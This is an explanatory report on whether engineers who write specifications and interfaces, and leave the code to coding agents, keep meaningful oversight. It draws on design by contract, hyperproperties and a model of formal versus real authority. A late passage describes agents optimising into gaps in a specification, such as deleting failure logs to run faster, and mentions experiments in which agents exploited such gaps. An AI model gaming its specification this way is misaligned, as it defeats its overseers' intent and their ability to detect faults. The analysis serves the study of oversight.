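# Does controlling specifications and interfaces preserve meaningful human oversight?

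## What it means to keep the specification and delegate the code

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. As these agents improved during 2025 and 2026, some software teams stopped writing code themselves, and a smaller number stopped reading it. People on these teams still decide what the program must do, how it divides into parts and how the parts connect, and the agent does the rest. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have both run projects in roughly this way. The underlying idea predates these agents. Since the 1980s, "design by contract" has defined a software component by what it guarantees to the code that calls it, so programmers can rely on those guarantees without knowing how the component fulfills them.

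It is less clear whether people who work this way remain in control of what gets built. Answering that requires a concrete case, defined terms and a standard for what counts as control.

### A payments service

Suppose one engineer owns an online shop's payments service. She defines three operations (charge a card, refund a charge, and look up a past charge) and the data formats. Every amount is a whole number of cents with a currency code, and every charge carries an identifier that the caller supplies. She also writes acceptance tests, which check, for instance, that a refund larger than the original charge fails and that two charge requests with the same identifier result in only one charge. A coding agent writes the rest, including the database tables, the calls to the card networks, the retries after a dropped connection, and the logging. The engineer reads none of the agent's code,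 and the service goes live when the tests pass.

The service's interface consists of its operations, their formats and the promises that go with them. It is the boundary through which other components or people use the service. The implementation is the code behind that boundary. The architecture is the division of the shop's whole system into components, and the rules for how they may depend on one another (for example, only the payments service may handle card numbers). A specification states what a program must do, in prose, as tests or in formal logic, so the owner's acceptance tests are part of one. Her intent is what she wants from the service, whether or not she has written it down.

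Intent and specification are easy to confuse. The owner wants no customer to pay twice. Her test sends the same request twice in a row but not at the same instant, so an implementation could pass and still charge twice when both copies arrive together. She also wants support staff to be able to find out why a charge failed, but she never wrote that down because it did not occur to her that anyone would build a service where they couldn't.

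### Spec-driven development

Practitioners call the general approach spec-driven development, though the term is loose. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) found people using "spec" to mean little more than a detailed prompt, and proposed a stricter definition: a structured, natural-language document that describes the software's behaviour and guides a coding agent. This is narrower than "specification" as defined above, which also includes tests and formal logic.

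Writing a spec leaves an agent far less to guess. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, compares two requests to an agent. The first is to add photo sharing to an app, which leaves the agent to guess at file formats, size limits, storage and permissions. The second specifies that users can upload JPEG or PNG files up to 10 megabytes, that only the uploader can delete a photo, where the photos are stored and how much to shrink them.

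Böckeler and Piskala both distinguish three degrees of the practice, according to what happens to the spec once the code exists:

1. Spec-first. The team writes a spec before the code and uses it for the task at hand. Afterwards they may throw it away or let it go stale. Amazon's Kiro works mostly this way, taking the developer through a requirements document, a design document and a task list.

2. Spec-anchored. The team keeps the spec and updates it whenever the behaviour changes, usually with tests that fail if spec and code drift apart. Cucumber, which runs plain-language scenarios as tests, is an older tool of this type. So is OpenAPI, a format for describing web interfaces, when a team pairs it with software that checks the running service against the description.

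3. Spec-as-source. People edit only the spec, and a machine generates the code from it. Car makers already do this with Simulink: engineers model a control algorithm, simulate it, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. Tessl is an attempt to bring the same discipline to general software with language models.

GitHub's Spec Kit is harder to place. GitHub describes its specs as living documents, but Böckeler noticed that the tool opened a new branch for every spec, which suggests that each spec lasts only as long as one change request. She classed it as spec-first, though she tried these tools in September 2025 and they change quickly. The payments owner is at the spec-as-source end because she never touches the code. However, her agent revises an existing codebase, while in a pure version of spec-as-source it would regenerate the code from the spec.

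Piskala also separates the spec, which covers what the software should do, from a plan, which covers how it should do it, including the architecture, data models, interfaces and choice of technology. By this division, the payments owner keeps the whole spec and part of the plan, because she has settled the interface but left the database to the agent. Böckeler found this distinction hard to maintain in practice and was often unsure when to describe only behaviour and when to add technical detail.

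A more serious disagreement is over whether spec-as-source stops code from drifting away from the spec. Piskala argues that it does so by design, because code that a machine regenerates from the spec always matches it. This holds if the generator is reliable, as a certified one for embedded code is meant to be. But when Böckeler used a language model to generate code several times from one Tessl spec, she got different results and had to make the spec more and more specific to get repeatable ones. She was reminded of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from diagrams and small formal languages, which never caught on because it was rigid and took a lot of work to maintain. Language models remove much of that work, but also the predictability and the tools that could check a formal model for gaps. Piskala's claim that the code always matches the spec therefore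 assumes a reliable generator, and someone has to check that assumption.

### Who thinks the code still needs a reader

*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which starts at autocomplete and passes through a stage where the human is a full-time code reviewer. At the next level, people work on specs and plans while agents build the software. The top level is the "dark factory", named after plants where robots work with the lights off. Practitioners disagree about how far up this scale a responsible team can go.

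Some hold that specifications and checks are enough. Ankit Jain's *How to Kill the Code Review* gives the fullest argument, though Jain runs a company that sells infrastructure to teams using agents. He argues that agents produce more code than anyone can read, and that reviewers were already approving changes after a skim. People should therefore review specs, constraints and acceptance criteria before the code is written. Further checks would follow, mostly by machine, in layers because no single check catches everything. Several agents attempt the same task, and the best result is kept. Tests and type checks pass or fail. Each agent can touch only the files its task requires, and a change to login code or a database schema goes to a person. Another agent tries to break the result. The payments owner could use one of Jain's examples, a rule that all amounts in payments code use a single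 Money type. Jain adds that the checks must come from the spec, because tests invented by the agent that wrote the code would themselves need checking.

StrongDM made this position a rule. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, states that humans must neither write nor review the code. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, takes a milder position and argues that people should work "on the loop". When an agent produces something bad, they should change the specifications, checks and guidance around it, then have the agent redo the work. Morris still cares whether the code is clean, arguing that agents work faster in a clean codebase.

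Others disagree, holding that someone must still understand the code. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that a human has to be accountable because an AI system cannot suffer consequences, and that nobody can be responsible for what they do not understand. Understanding the code also allows people to reason about a failure and fix it when the AI cannot. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that teams that drop human review invert the way responsibility for software is assigned, and that regulation is not ready for this. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang (2025), argues that the team must keep a shared vision of what the system should do, because language models start every run without a memory of it. Yang's demand is weaker than Ewerlöf's, since a team that never reads code could in principle meet it if its members know their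 specification well enough.

A third group thinks the need for human review depends on the stakes. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount depends on how much damage a fault would do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A configuration change gets an automatic style check and a glance, while a change to a payments path gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and a human who owns that system. Ewerlöf is closer to this view than the title suggests, and doesn't require people to read the code of personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts. Majors (2026), in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, thinks code has become disposable, but says she is not telling teams to drop review now. In a talk, *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code* (2026), she says that treating code as disposable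 first requires stable contracts and bounded interfaces.

Reversibility also matters. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, from Mozilla.ai, argues that if people cannot reason about every line, safety has to come from limiting damage, noticing failures quickly and recovering automatically. Jain likewise wants teams to ship fast and revert faster. This is persuasive for a web page but only partly so for the payments service. Its owner can restore yesterday's code in minutes, but that does not return money the service took wrongly or recover records it overwrote. She needs to be able to reverse the effects of a change, which is often much harder than reversing the change itself.

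None of these camps defends shipping unchecked code to people who depend on it. Their main disagreement seems to be whether a system can have properties that matter to its owner but that only someone who knows the code would notice. Osmani thinks it can, and points to requirements that nobody thought to write down, which an AI reviewer rarely flags. Most of Jain's layers compare the code with something a person has already stated, so they offer limited help with unwritten requirements.

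### A standard for meaningful oversight

"Control" needs a definition that leaves open whether the payments owner still has it. She does not read every line but does have the final say, so defining control as either one would settle the question by definition.

Philosophers faced a similar problem in the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states agreed that "meaningful human control" was needed, but few could define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, drawing on theories of free will and moral responsibility.

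The tracking condition requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets it only if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different, so good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly separated wolves from huskies, but did so by the snow in the background. A payments service that refused oversized refunds only for the amounts in the acceptance tests would fail the condition in the same way.

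The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so the condition would fail if the company behind the coding agent knew its weaknesses but assumed that customers would check the output, while the payments owner accepted responsibility but overrated the agent.

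The account favours neither camp. On this account, a person can control an outcome that is distant in time or space, which helps the case for working through specifications. But human presence is not enough for control, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve one by one. Baum and colleagues argue that the human should set an agenda of rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent acts, inspect what it did afterwards, and revise the agenda. This is probably the best philosophical defence of keeping the specification and delegating the work, but it requires inspection, so it does not cover an owner who writes specifications and never checks the results.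 Baum and colleagues also take seriously the objection that agendas and inspection records may create only an illusion of control. Böckeler had the same worry after watching an agent mistake notes on existing code for a new specification and duplicate that code.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a more practical source. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what providers of high-risk AI systems must enable human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

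- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- (c) interpret that output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Amendments in July 2026 set these dates, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites delayed technical standards as one reason. Even after those dates, a coding agent will not count as high-risk just because it writes code. Article 14 is useful here as a list of what legislators thought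 an overseer needs.

Neither source fits software development exactly. The philosophical conditions are general, and Article 14 concerns people who oversee a finished AI system, whereas the payments owner has to worry about both the agent and the service it builds. Together, the two sources suggest four abilities for controlling the service, though the list is this report's own.

- To direct. The owner can get the service to do what she intends, and when her intent changes she can get the service to change with it. This is the tracking condition in working clothes.
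- To detect. She can notice when the service departs from her intent, including on points that her specification does not mention. This comes from the demand that tracking be verifiable, and from (a) and (b).
- To understand. She knows enough about how the service works to predict what it will do in a new situation and to explain a failure. This comes from tracing, and from (a) and (c). How much is enough is what Ewerlöf and Jain disagree about.
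- To correct. She can stop the service, reverse its effects where that is still possible, and repair it so that the fault does not return. This comes from (d) and (e).

The owner's acceptance that others may hold her responsible is also part of tracing, but it is intentionally left out of the list. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who deploys an agent can owe others an answer for harm even when she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. If so, a company can make the payments owner fully answerable for a service that she can neither follow nor fix, so her answerability is not evidence that she controls it.

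An owner can have some of these abilities without the others, and each is a matter of degree. For example, an owner who restores last night's version has corrected a fault without understanding it. Owners did not fully have all four abilities before agents arrived, either. According to Jain, reviewers often skimmed long changes and approved them anyway. The fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary team that writes and reviews its own code, lapses included.

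## What a contract guarantees and what it leaves open

Between 1969 and 1994, computer scientists made the idea behind design by contract precise enough to use in proofs. Their results are useful to the payments owner, but narrower than they first sound.

### Hiding decisions behind an interface

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a program into parts. The test case was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by moving words from the front to the back, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. The usual design made each processing step a module, so the modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing all worked directly on shared tables in memory. Parnas proposed that each module should instead hide one design decision that was likely to change, which is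 now called information hiding. In this design, only one module depends on how the program stores lines, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. If programmers later pack the characters into memory differently, they have to change every module in the first design but only one in the second.

Parnas expected this to let separate groups work with little communication, and to make it possible to change one module drastically without changing the others and to study a system one module at a time. The last benefit matters most for understanding, though Parnas presented the second design's greater clarity as a subjective judgement and did not measure it.

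An interface can also specify too much. Parnas's own design fixed the order of the rotations, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out an otherwise reasonable program that produced them alphabetically from the start, and Parnas called this restriction a design error. So some gaps in a specification are deliberate. The payments owner says nothing about the database because she wants the agent to be free to change it.

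### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

Hidden code is only useful to a caller who knows what it will do. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, supplied a notation for this, which people now usually write as

{P} C {Q}

Here P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end.

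The words "and C finishes" matter because this kind of triple guarantees nothing about a program that never stops. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q and leaving a remainder r. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that if the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The proof is valid even though the program subtracts zero forever when y is zero. Many later tools therefore also require a proof that the program terminates. One is Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

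*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats the two conditions as a division of responsibility and illustrates it with a Paris courier. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a client whose parcel is too big. In software, likewise, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the component. Checking contracts as a program runs helps people detect faults, and the owner can see from a failed check which side is to blame before she has read any code.

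Researchers disagree about what a component should do when a caller breaks its precondition. Meyer wanted components to leave such cases unchecked, because duplicate checks add complexity, which causes bugs. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) recommends the opposite for security. Its example is a function specified to return the first item of a list, with no specified behavior for empty lists. A malicious programmer can make the function return a secret whenever the list is empty and still prove that it meets the specification. Meyer's advice seems right when one team controls all the callers and checks them. The payments service takes requests over a network from software that could be faulty or hostile, so its owner should specify a response to every possible request, including malformed ones.

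### What the guarantee says

Suppose the agent rewrites the payments service. The shop will keep working if the new version meets the old contract. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives a general rule for when one kind of object can stand in for another. Anything a programmer can prove about the original from its specification must also be true of the replacement. A replacement can therefore require less of its callers and guarantee them more, but not the reverse. For example, a new payments service could start accepting a second currency, but it could not start refusing charges below 50 cents if the old contract allowed them.

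Components with matching data formats are not necessarily interchangeable. Liskov and Wing point out that a stack and a queue can both have operations for adding and removing an item, with identical types. But a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest, so a program written for one will probably fail with the other. Either could replace a collection whose contract requires only that it return some item.

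Suppose someone can show that a caller is correct while assuming nothing about C except the contract {P} C {Q}. Then the caller remains correct if any other component C′ replaces C, as long as {P} C′ {Q} also holds.

This result lets the payments owner discard an implementation she has never read, have the agent write another, and keep every property of the shop that follows from the contract. She can therefore correct faults without understanding the old code. The guarantee holds only if the new component meets the contract. Passing some tests is evidence of this, but not proof. Callers must also respect the precondition and not rely on anything the contract leaves out. Liskov and Wing limit their rule to safety properties, which say that nothing bad happens. The rule does not cover promises that something good eventually happens, such as that the service will sooner or later settle every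 pending refund.

### Counting what a contract permits

How much a contract pins down varies enormously, and for small examples it is possible to count. Write x for the input, y for the output, and Q(x, y) for the statement that y is acceptable for x. The set of permitted outputs is then

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

Take a function that sorts three digits, and give it the input 3, 1, 2.

| What the contract requires of the output | Permitted outputs |
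|---|---|
| Three digits (the type alone) | 1,000 |
| Three digits in ascending order | 220 |
| A rearrangement of the input | 6 |
| In ascending order and a rearrangement of the input | 1 |

Someone asked to specify a function that sorts three digits will often write only "the result is in order." The type permits 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 outputs, and this contract narrows them to (12 × 11 × 10) ÷ 6 = 220, the number of ways to pick three digits when repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter. If the input contains 1, 2 and 3, the contract permits the correct output, 1, 2, 3, but also 0, 0, 0 and 218 others.

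Tests narrow the set in a different way, by fixing the output for individual inputs. This function has 1,000 possible inputs, so testing twenty of them leaves 980 for which any three digits will do. People reasonably expect a function that gets twenty cases right to get the rest right too, but that expectation comes from experience of how programmers write code, not from the tests. The payments owner's acceptance tests likewise leave open the response to every request she did not think to try.

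*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses A(x) to classify specifications. A strong specification permits exactly one output for every valid input, and a weak one permits more than one for at least one valid input. The two degenerate categories are vacuous specifications, which have a precondition that no input satisfies, and infeasible ones, which permit no output for at least one valid input.

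They can often check strength mechanically. Their tool writes a small program that calls a method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the method's contract, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows a single result for that input. To show that a contract is weak, the tool looks for a second implementation that also passes verification but gives a different answer. One method in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code returns 462. The tool replaced the method's body with `return 0`, and the new version also passed verification.

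A strong specification can still be wrong. If a sorting contract requires "largest first" but its author wanted smallest first, the only permitted output is wrong. Silva and colleagues note that strength concerns only the specification, while correctness also depends on what someone intended. Weakness is not always a fault either, as Parnas's excess ordering rule shows. The owner needs a contract that is strong on the points she cares about, and a tool that has only the contract as input cannot identify those points.

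### What the strongest sorting contract leaves open

"In order and a rearrangement of the input" fixes the answer completely. It says nothing about how the program arrives at it. As Jaeger and Hardin explain, the usual proof that a program meets its specification treats the program as a black box in which only inputs and outputs count, so all sorting methods are equal. That leaves at least the following open:

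- Running time. A program could sort a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. With three digits nobody would notice. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a machine that tried a billion every second could need 77 years.
- Memory. The program could use a few bytes or all the memory on the machine, and starve everything else that runs there.
- Side effects. It could delete a file or alter a database record on the way to the right answer.
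- Data sent elsewhere. It could send a copy of its input to an outside server, which for a payments service would be far worse than a wrong answer.
- Intermediate states. Jaeger and Hardin describe a specification for an airlock that never allows both doors to be open at once. In the formal method they use, that rule applies before and after each operation but not during one. An implementation can therefore open both doors, wait, lock one again, and still pass.
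- The code itself. The contract permits code that no person or agent could later modify.

The owner can close several of these gaps by specifying more. She can set limits on time and memory. Liskov and Wing's specifications include a list of the objects that an operation may change, and the operation must leave everything else unchanged. She can also have the operating system or network block connections to addresses she hasn't approved, which works without anyone reading the code. These measures are good and fairly easy to apply, but each requires her to think of the problem first.

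### Requirements that no single run can break

She could also think of requirements that she can't express as conditions on inputs and outputs. Suppose a specification includes an operation that returns either true or false, with no rule for choosing between them. Jaeger and Hardin give an implementation that copies a private key when it starts. Each call returns true or false according to the last binary digit of the copy, then drops that digit. Someone can therefore read a 256-bit key by calling the operation 256 times, even though the specification allows every answer.

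A stricter output check would not help, because true and false are both permitted answers. The fault appears only when someone compares runs and finds that the answers change when the key changes.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. It models a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a system as the set of all the runs it could produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to that set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is an ordinary property, because an inspector can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, and therefore a set of sets of runs. "What outsiders see does not depend on the secret" is a hyperproperty. So is an average response time under one second across all runs, because whether a slow response is acceptable depends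 on how fast the others were.

This matters for the replacement guarantee because an implementation usually makes choices that its specification left open, so its runs are a subset of those the specification permits. If every permitted run is acceptable, so is every run in the subset. Ordinary properties therefore survive, but hyperproperties may not. Among all permitted runs, every pattern of true and false answers occurs with every key, so the answers reveal nothing about the key. The leaking program keeps only the runs in which the pattern matches the key. Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that always survive as those for which removing runs from an acceptable system always leaves an acceptable system.

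An implementation can comply with its contract and still treat customers unequally, even if nobody intends harm. Suppose the payments owner allows the service either to accept a borderline charge or to hold it for review. An implementation might hold nearly all the borderline charges from one postcode and accept nearly all those from another. Each decision would be within the contract, and the log of any one charge would look fine.

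Researchers have found several remedies:

- Removing the choice. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) rules out specifications that leave open anything a user can see, and reports that seL4 and CertiKOS, two operating-system kernels with machine-checked proofs, do likewise. It argues from these successes that the restriction costs little in practice. That may be less true of ordinary business software, where much of the looseness is useful.
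- Requiring that the system look the same to an observer whatever the secret is and however the program makes its open choices. This property, observational determinism, survives replacement. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes it as a conservative approach, which in effect assumes that an attacker may pick the implementation.
- Stating the comparison between runs directly. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) extends Hoare's triples to sets of runs, and can prove or disprove any hyperproperty of runs that terminate.

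An owner can specify these requirements, but needs a richer kind of contract, and someone has to check the implementation against it. Fixing the output alone is not quite enough either. Jaeger and Hardin tighten one specification until the result can depend only on public data, then show an implementation that returns the right result after a short or a long wait, depending on the administrator's password. The payments owner can test her postcode worry more easily, by submitting pairs of charges that differ only in the postcode and seeing whether the decisions differ. This will catch crude cases, but only if she has thought of the problem.

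### Putting components together

The owner also keeps control of the architecture, and the theory offers a way to reason about a whole system from its parts. Hoare's version covers programs that run one after another. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} holds, because R is both the postcondition of C₁ and the precondition of C₂.

Components that run side by side need a more general form, the assume-guarantee rule. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that component M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. The simplest version of the rule is:

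if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then M₁ and M₂ running together guarantee G.

When one component guarantees a condition unconditionally, and a second needs only that condition to meet its own guarantee, nobody has to examine the two together. For example, if a checkout page always sends a new identifier with each purchase, and the payments service guarantees one charge per identifier, then together they charge once per purchase. The second guarantee depends on the assumption, but engineers who reuse a component can easily carry over its guarantee and forget the assumption, as happened with software on the first Ariane 5 rocket.

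Often each component depends on the other, which takes more care. If both make "never" promises, we can reason one step at a time. Neither has broken its promise at the start, and each keeps its promise at the next step as long as the other has kept its own so far, so neither ever breaks it. This reasoning fails for "eventually" promises. A warehouse might promise to ship once the payments service has taken the money, while the service promises to take the money once the warehouse has shipped. Both can keep their promises forever without the customer receiving anything.

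Timing causes trouble even with simple preconditions. Meyer describes a caller that checks that a queue has room and then adds an item. This is safe in a program that does one thing at a time, but when several callers share the queue, another may fill it between the check and the addition. The duplicate charge that the payments owner's test missed happens the same way. Two copies of a request both check for an existing charge under the request's identifier, both find none, and both charge the card.

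Other problems arise even when every component keeps its contract and every assumption holds. For example, a checkout page might call a payments service, which calls a card-network client, which calls the card network. Each of the three callers has a sensible rule that it may make up to three attempts before giving up. If the card network is failing, each attempt by the page triggers three by the service, and each of those triggers three by the client. One customer's click then produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to a network that may be failing because it is overloaded. A fourth layer with the same rule would raise the total to 81.

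Anyone can get 27 by multiplying the numbers in the local contracts. But there is no contract for the whole system that rules out 27, and no person or tool that checks the parts against one. An owner who controls the architecture is well placed to set and enforce such a limit, for instance by allowing only one layer to retry, but she has to know that the layers retry. The payments owner left retries to the agent as an implementation detail, which was reasonable for a single component.

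### Callers that rely on more than the promise

The replacement guarantee protects callers that depend only on the contract. Hyrum's law, an observation from experience named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it, whatever the contract promises. Suppose the payments service promises to list a customer's charges by date but does not specify an order for charges made on the same day. The first implementation happens to put the newest of those first. A programmer on another team notices this and builds a page that shows the first item as "your latest payment". A new implementation can order same-day charges differently and still conform to the contract, but the page may then show the wrong payment.

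Hoare had seen the same problem in programs that accidentally relied on a peculiarity of one computer and failed on the next. He proposed proving programs correct from the general rules alone, because the proof would fail at the point where a program depended on such a peculiarity. That works for callers that someone verifies, but few callers are verified. Another defence is to make unpromised behaviour visibly unreliable. The Go programming language varies the order in which a program visits the entries of a hash map, so programmers soon learn not to rely on it.

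Hyrum's law probably matters more when agents write the code. A human team tends to edit a working implementation, so its accidental behaviour can stay the same for years. If a team regenerates a component every week, the code may vary as Böckeler's did, and each new version can break callers that relied on how the last one behaved. Checking the code against the contract won't reveal the problem, because the contract permits both behaviours.

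### Does a complete specification have to be as long as the code?

Programmers often object that a specification detailed enough to settle everything would be the program, written in another language. If that is right, an owner who keeps the specification and delegates the code must either leave gaps in the specification or do the programming herself.

A complete specification of a program's outputs can be much shorter than the program. It only has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which for some problems is far easier than producing a right answer. One short sentence is the complete contract for every sorting method, including those that run to hundreds of lines. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of the whole-number square root of n, defined as the whole number s for which s² ≤ n < (s + 1)². This definition permits exactly one answer for every n without giving a method for finding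 it. A complete specification of the outputs also never needs to be much longer than the code, because "return whatever this program returns" is already one, though an owner who relied on it would have to read the program.

The objection is much stronger for software that doesn't follow a simple rule. A refund policy might allow 30 days for most goods, 60 for members, store credit only for sale items, nothing for gift cards, and an exception for faulty items that overrides the rest. The specification and the code would both have to list these cases, so neither would be much shorter than the other. Böckeler's increasingly specific Tessl spec also supports the objection. The objection gets stronger still as the owner adds requirements on timing, logging, side effects and intermediate states, because these describe how the program works and not only what it returns.

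A specification should cover what matters to its owner, however, not everything the code does. Parnas counted one unnecessary promise as a mistake, and an owner who specified every log line would lose most of what she gained by delegating. How much shorter than the code the specification can be depends on how much of what she cares about follows from a few general rules and how much is irregular detail, and a payments service has plenty of both.

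### Who fills the space that is left

The implementer decides whatever the contract leaves open, and the consequences depend heavily on how it chooses. The weak sorting contract, "three digits in order", permits 220 outputs, and three very different implementers could all meet it in full. An ordinary programmer would understand that the author wants sorting and write a function that is right for all 1,000 inputs. An implementer that picked permitted outputs at random would be right about once in 220 times. One that chose the shortest possible program would always return 0, 0, 0, which is right for a single input.

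Design by contract developed around implementers of the first type. Meyer's principle of "No Hidden Clauses", under which a client who meets the stated conditions is entitled to the stated result, applies to a fully spelled out contract between honest parties. Meyer also accepted that every contract can include unwritten general conditions, such as the law and common business practice. A human courier does not photograph the letters on the way, even without a clause forbidding it. Coding agents learn from large amounts of human code, so they too fill most gaps in the conventional way. An owner who has watched one do so for months may conclude that her contract covers more than it does.

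An implementer that optimises for something else behaves differently, even if it isn't malicious like Jaeger and Hardin's imaginary developer. Suppose the payments owner asks the agent to make the service faster. Recording why each charge failed takes time, and no test requires it, so removing those records improves the score. Support staff need them, but the owner never wrote that down. A careful programmer would probably have asked first. Training that rewards agents for passing tests gives them some reason to look for such gaps, and in experiments coding agents have exploited gaps.

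A missing clause matters much more when the implementer is an optimiser than when it is a conventional one. With a conventional implementer, a gap does harm only where convention differs from the owner's intent, and even a loose contract can work well for years. An optimiser picks whichever permitted behaviour scores best, so one harmful option among thousands will cause harm if it scores highest. When the owner forbids that option, the optimiser moves to the next best, which may also be harmful. A more capable optimiser will find openings that a weaker one missed, so an owner who upgrades the agent can lose control over the result even if the contract stays the same.

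## Why the right to decide can come apart from real control

The payments owner can reject anything the agent writes. Nobody can take that right from her, but its value depends on whether she knows enough to use it. Economists reached this conclusion about managers and their subordinates, and much of it also applies to people who delegate coding.

### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several options or do nothing. The options look identical until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither party would pick one at random. For the payments service, the options might be different ways to handle a connection that drops halfway through a charge.

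The principal learns what every option is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. This gives three cases:

- If the principal is informed, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent is informed, he proposes the option he prefers and she approves it. She cannot tell whether a better one exists, and on average she expects to gain from his.
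- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The agent therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, although the principal never gives up the right to overrule him. His preferred option is also hers with probability α. In the simplest version of the model, an option that suits only the agent is worth nothing to her. If her own preferred option is worth 1, and we leave out the effort of investigating, her expected benefit is

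E + (1 − E)eα

Suppose the agent is usually well informed, with e = 0.9, and the principal starts paying less attention.

| | E = 0.7 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Agent effectively decides | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Neither knows enough to act | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Principal's expected benefit if α = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Principal's expected benefit if α = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

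An overseer who doesn't investigate the agent's choices loses fairly little of her benefit if the agent usually wants what she wants, but more than half if it usually doesn't. To tell which case she is in, she needs to know how often their preferences match (α), and she learns that mainly by investigating the agent's choices, which is the effort she hoped to save.

The model also gives a value for the right to overrule, found by comparing this principal with one who has handed the decision to the agent outright, while holding fixed how much each party knows. The right matters only when both are informed and they disagree, so it is worth Ee(1 − α). With α = 0.3, that is 0.44 when E is 0.7 and 0.06 when E is 0.1. The same right is therefore worth only a seventh as much when the principal knows so little.

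E can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. An uninformed principal already gets αe by approving what the agent proposes, so becoming informed gains her only 1 − αe. With α at 0.8, an agent that improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9 reduces this gain from 0.60 to 0.28, so a rational principal checks a better agent less. For example, as coding agents became more reliable, Willison (2026) stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for production systems, and felt guilty about it (*Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*). Aghion and Tirole identify two other pressures that reduce checking, both of which apply to an engineer running ten agents against a deadline: a principal with more subordinates has less attention for each, and an urgent decision gets a more cursory look.

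### Where software departs from the model

In the model, a principal learns everything or nothing, and learning takes effort. The payments owner's tests take almost no effort to run, but they cover only some properties of the code. In effect, she has a separate E for each property. It is close to 1 for oversized refunds, which she tests, and close to 0 for failure records, which she doesn't.

Tests also help when the agent's proposal could leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. The basic model assumes this can't happen, which is why she can safely approve a proposal unseen. But a payments service that loses money is worse than no service. Aghion and Tirole consider such a case in a footnote and find that even an ignorant principal has some power, because she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable information that rules out the harmful option. An owner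 who insists on passing tests does much the same. This gives her real control without reading any code, but only over harms she can name and rule out with evidence she can check.

The second limit appeared in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows one operator on one platform. A staging copy of the system worked well for checking behaviour that the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery, where the operator depended on evidence that the software itself generated. This is a single case, but an owner could easily fail to notice that these features are broken until she needs them.

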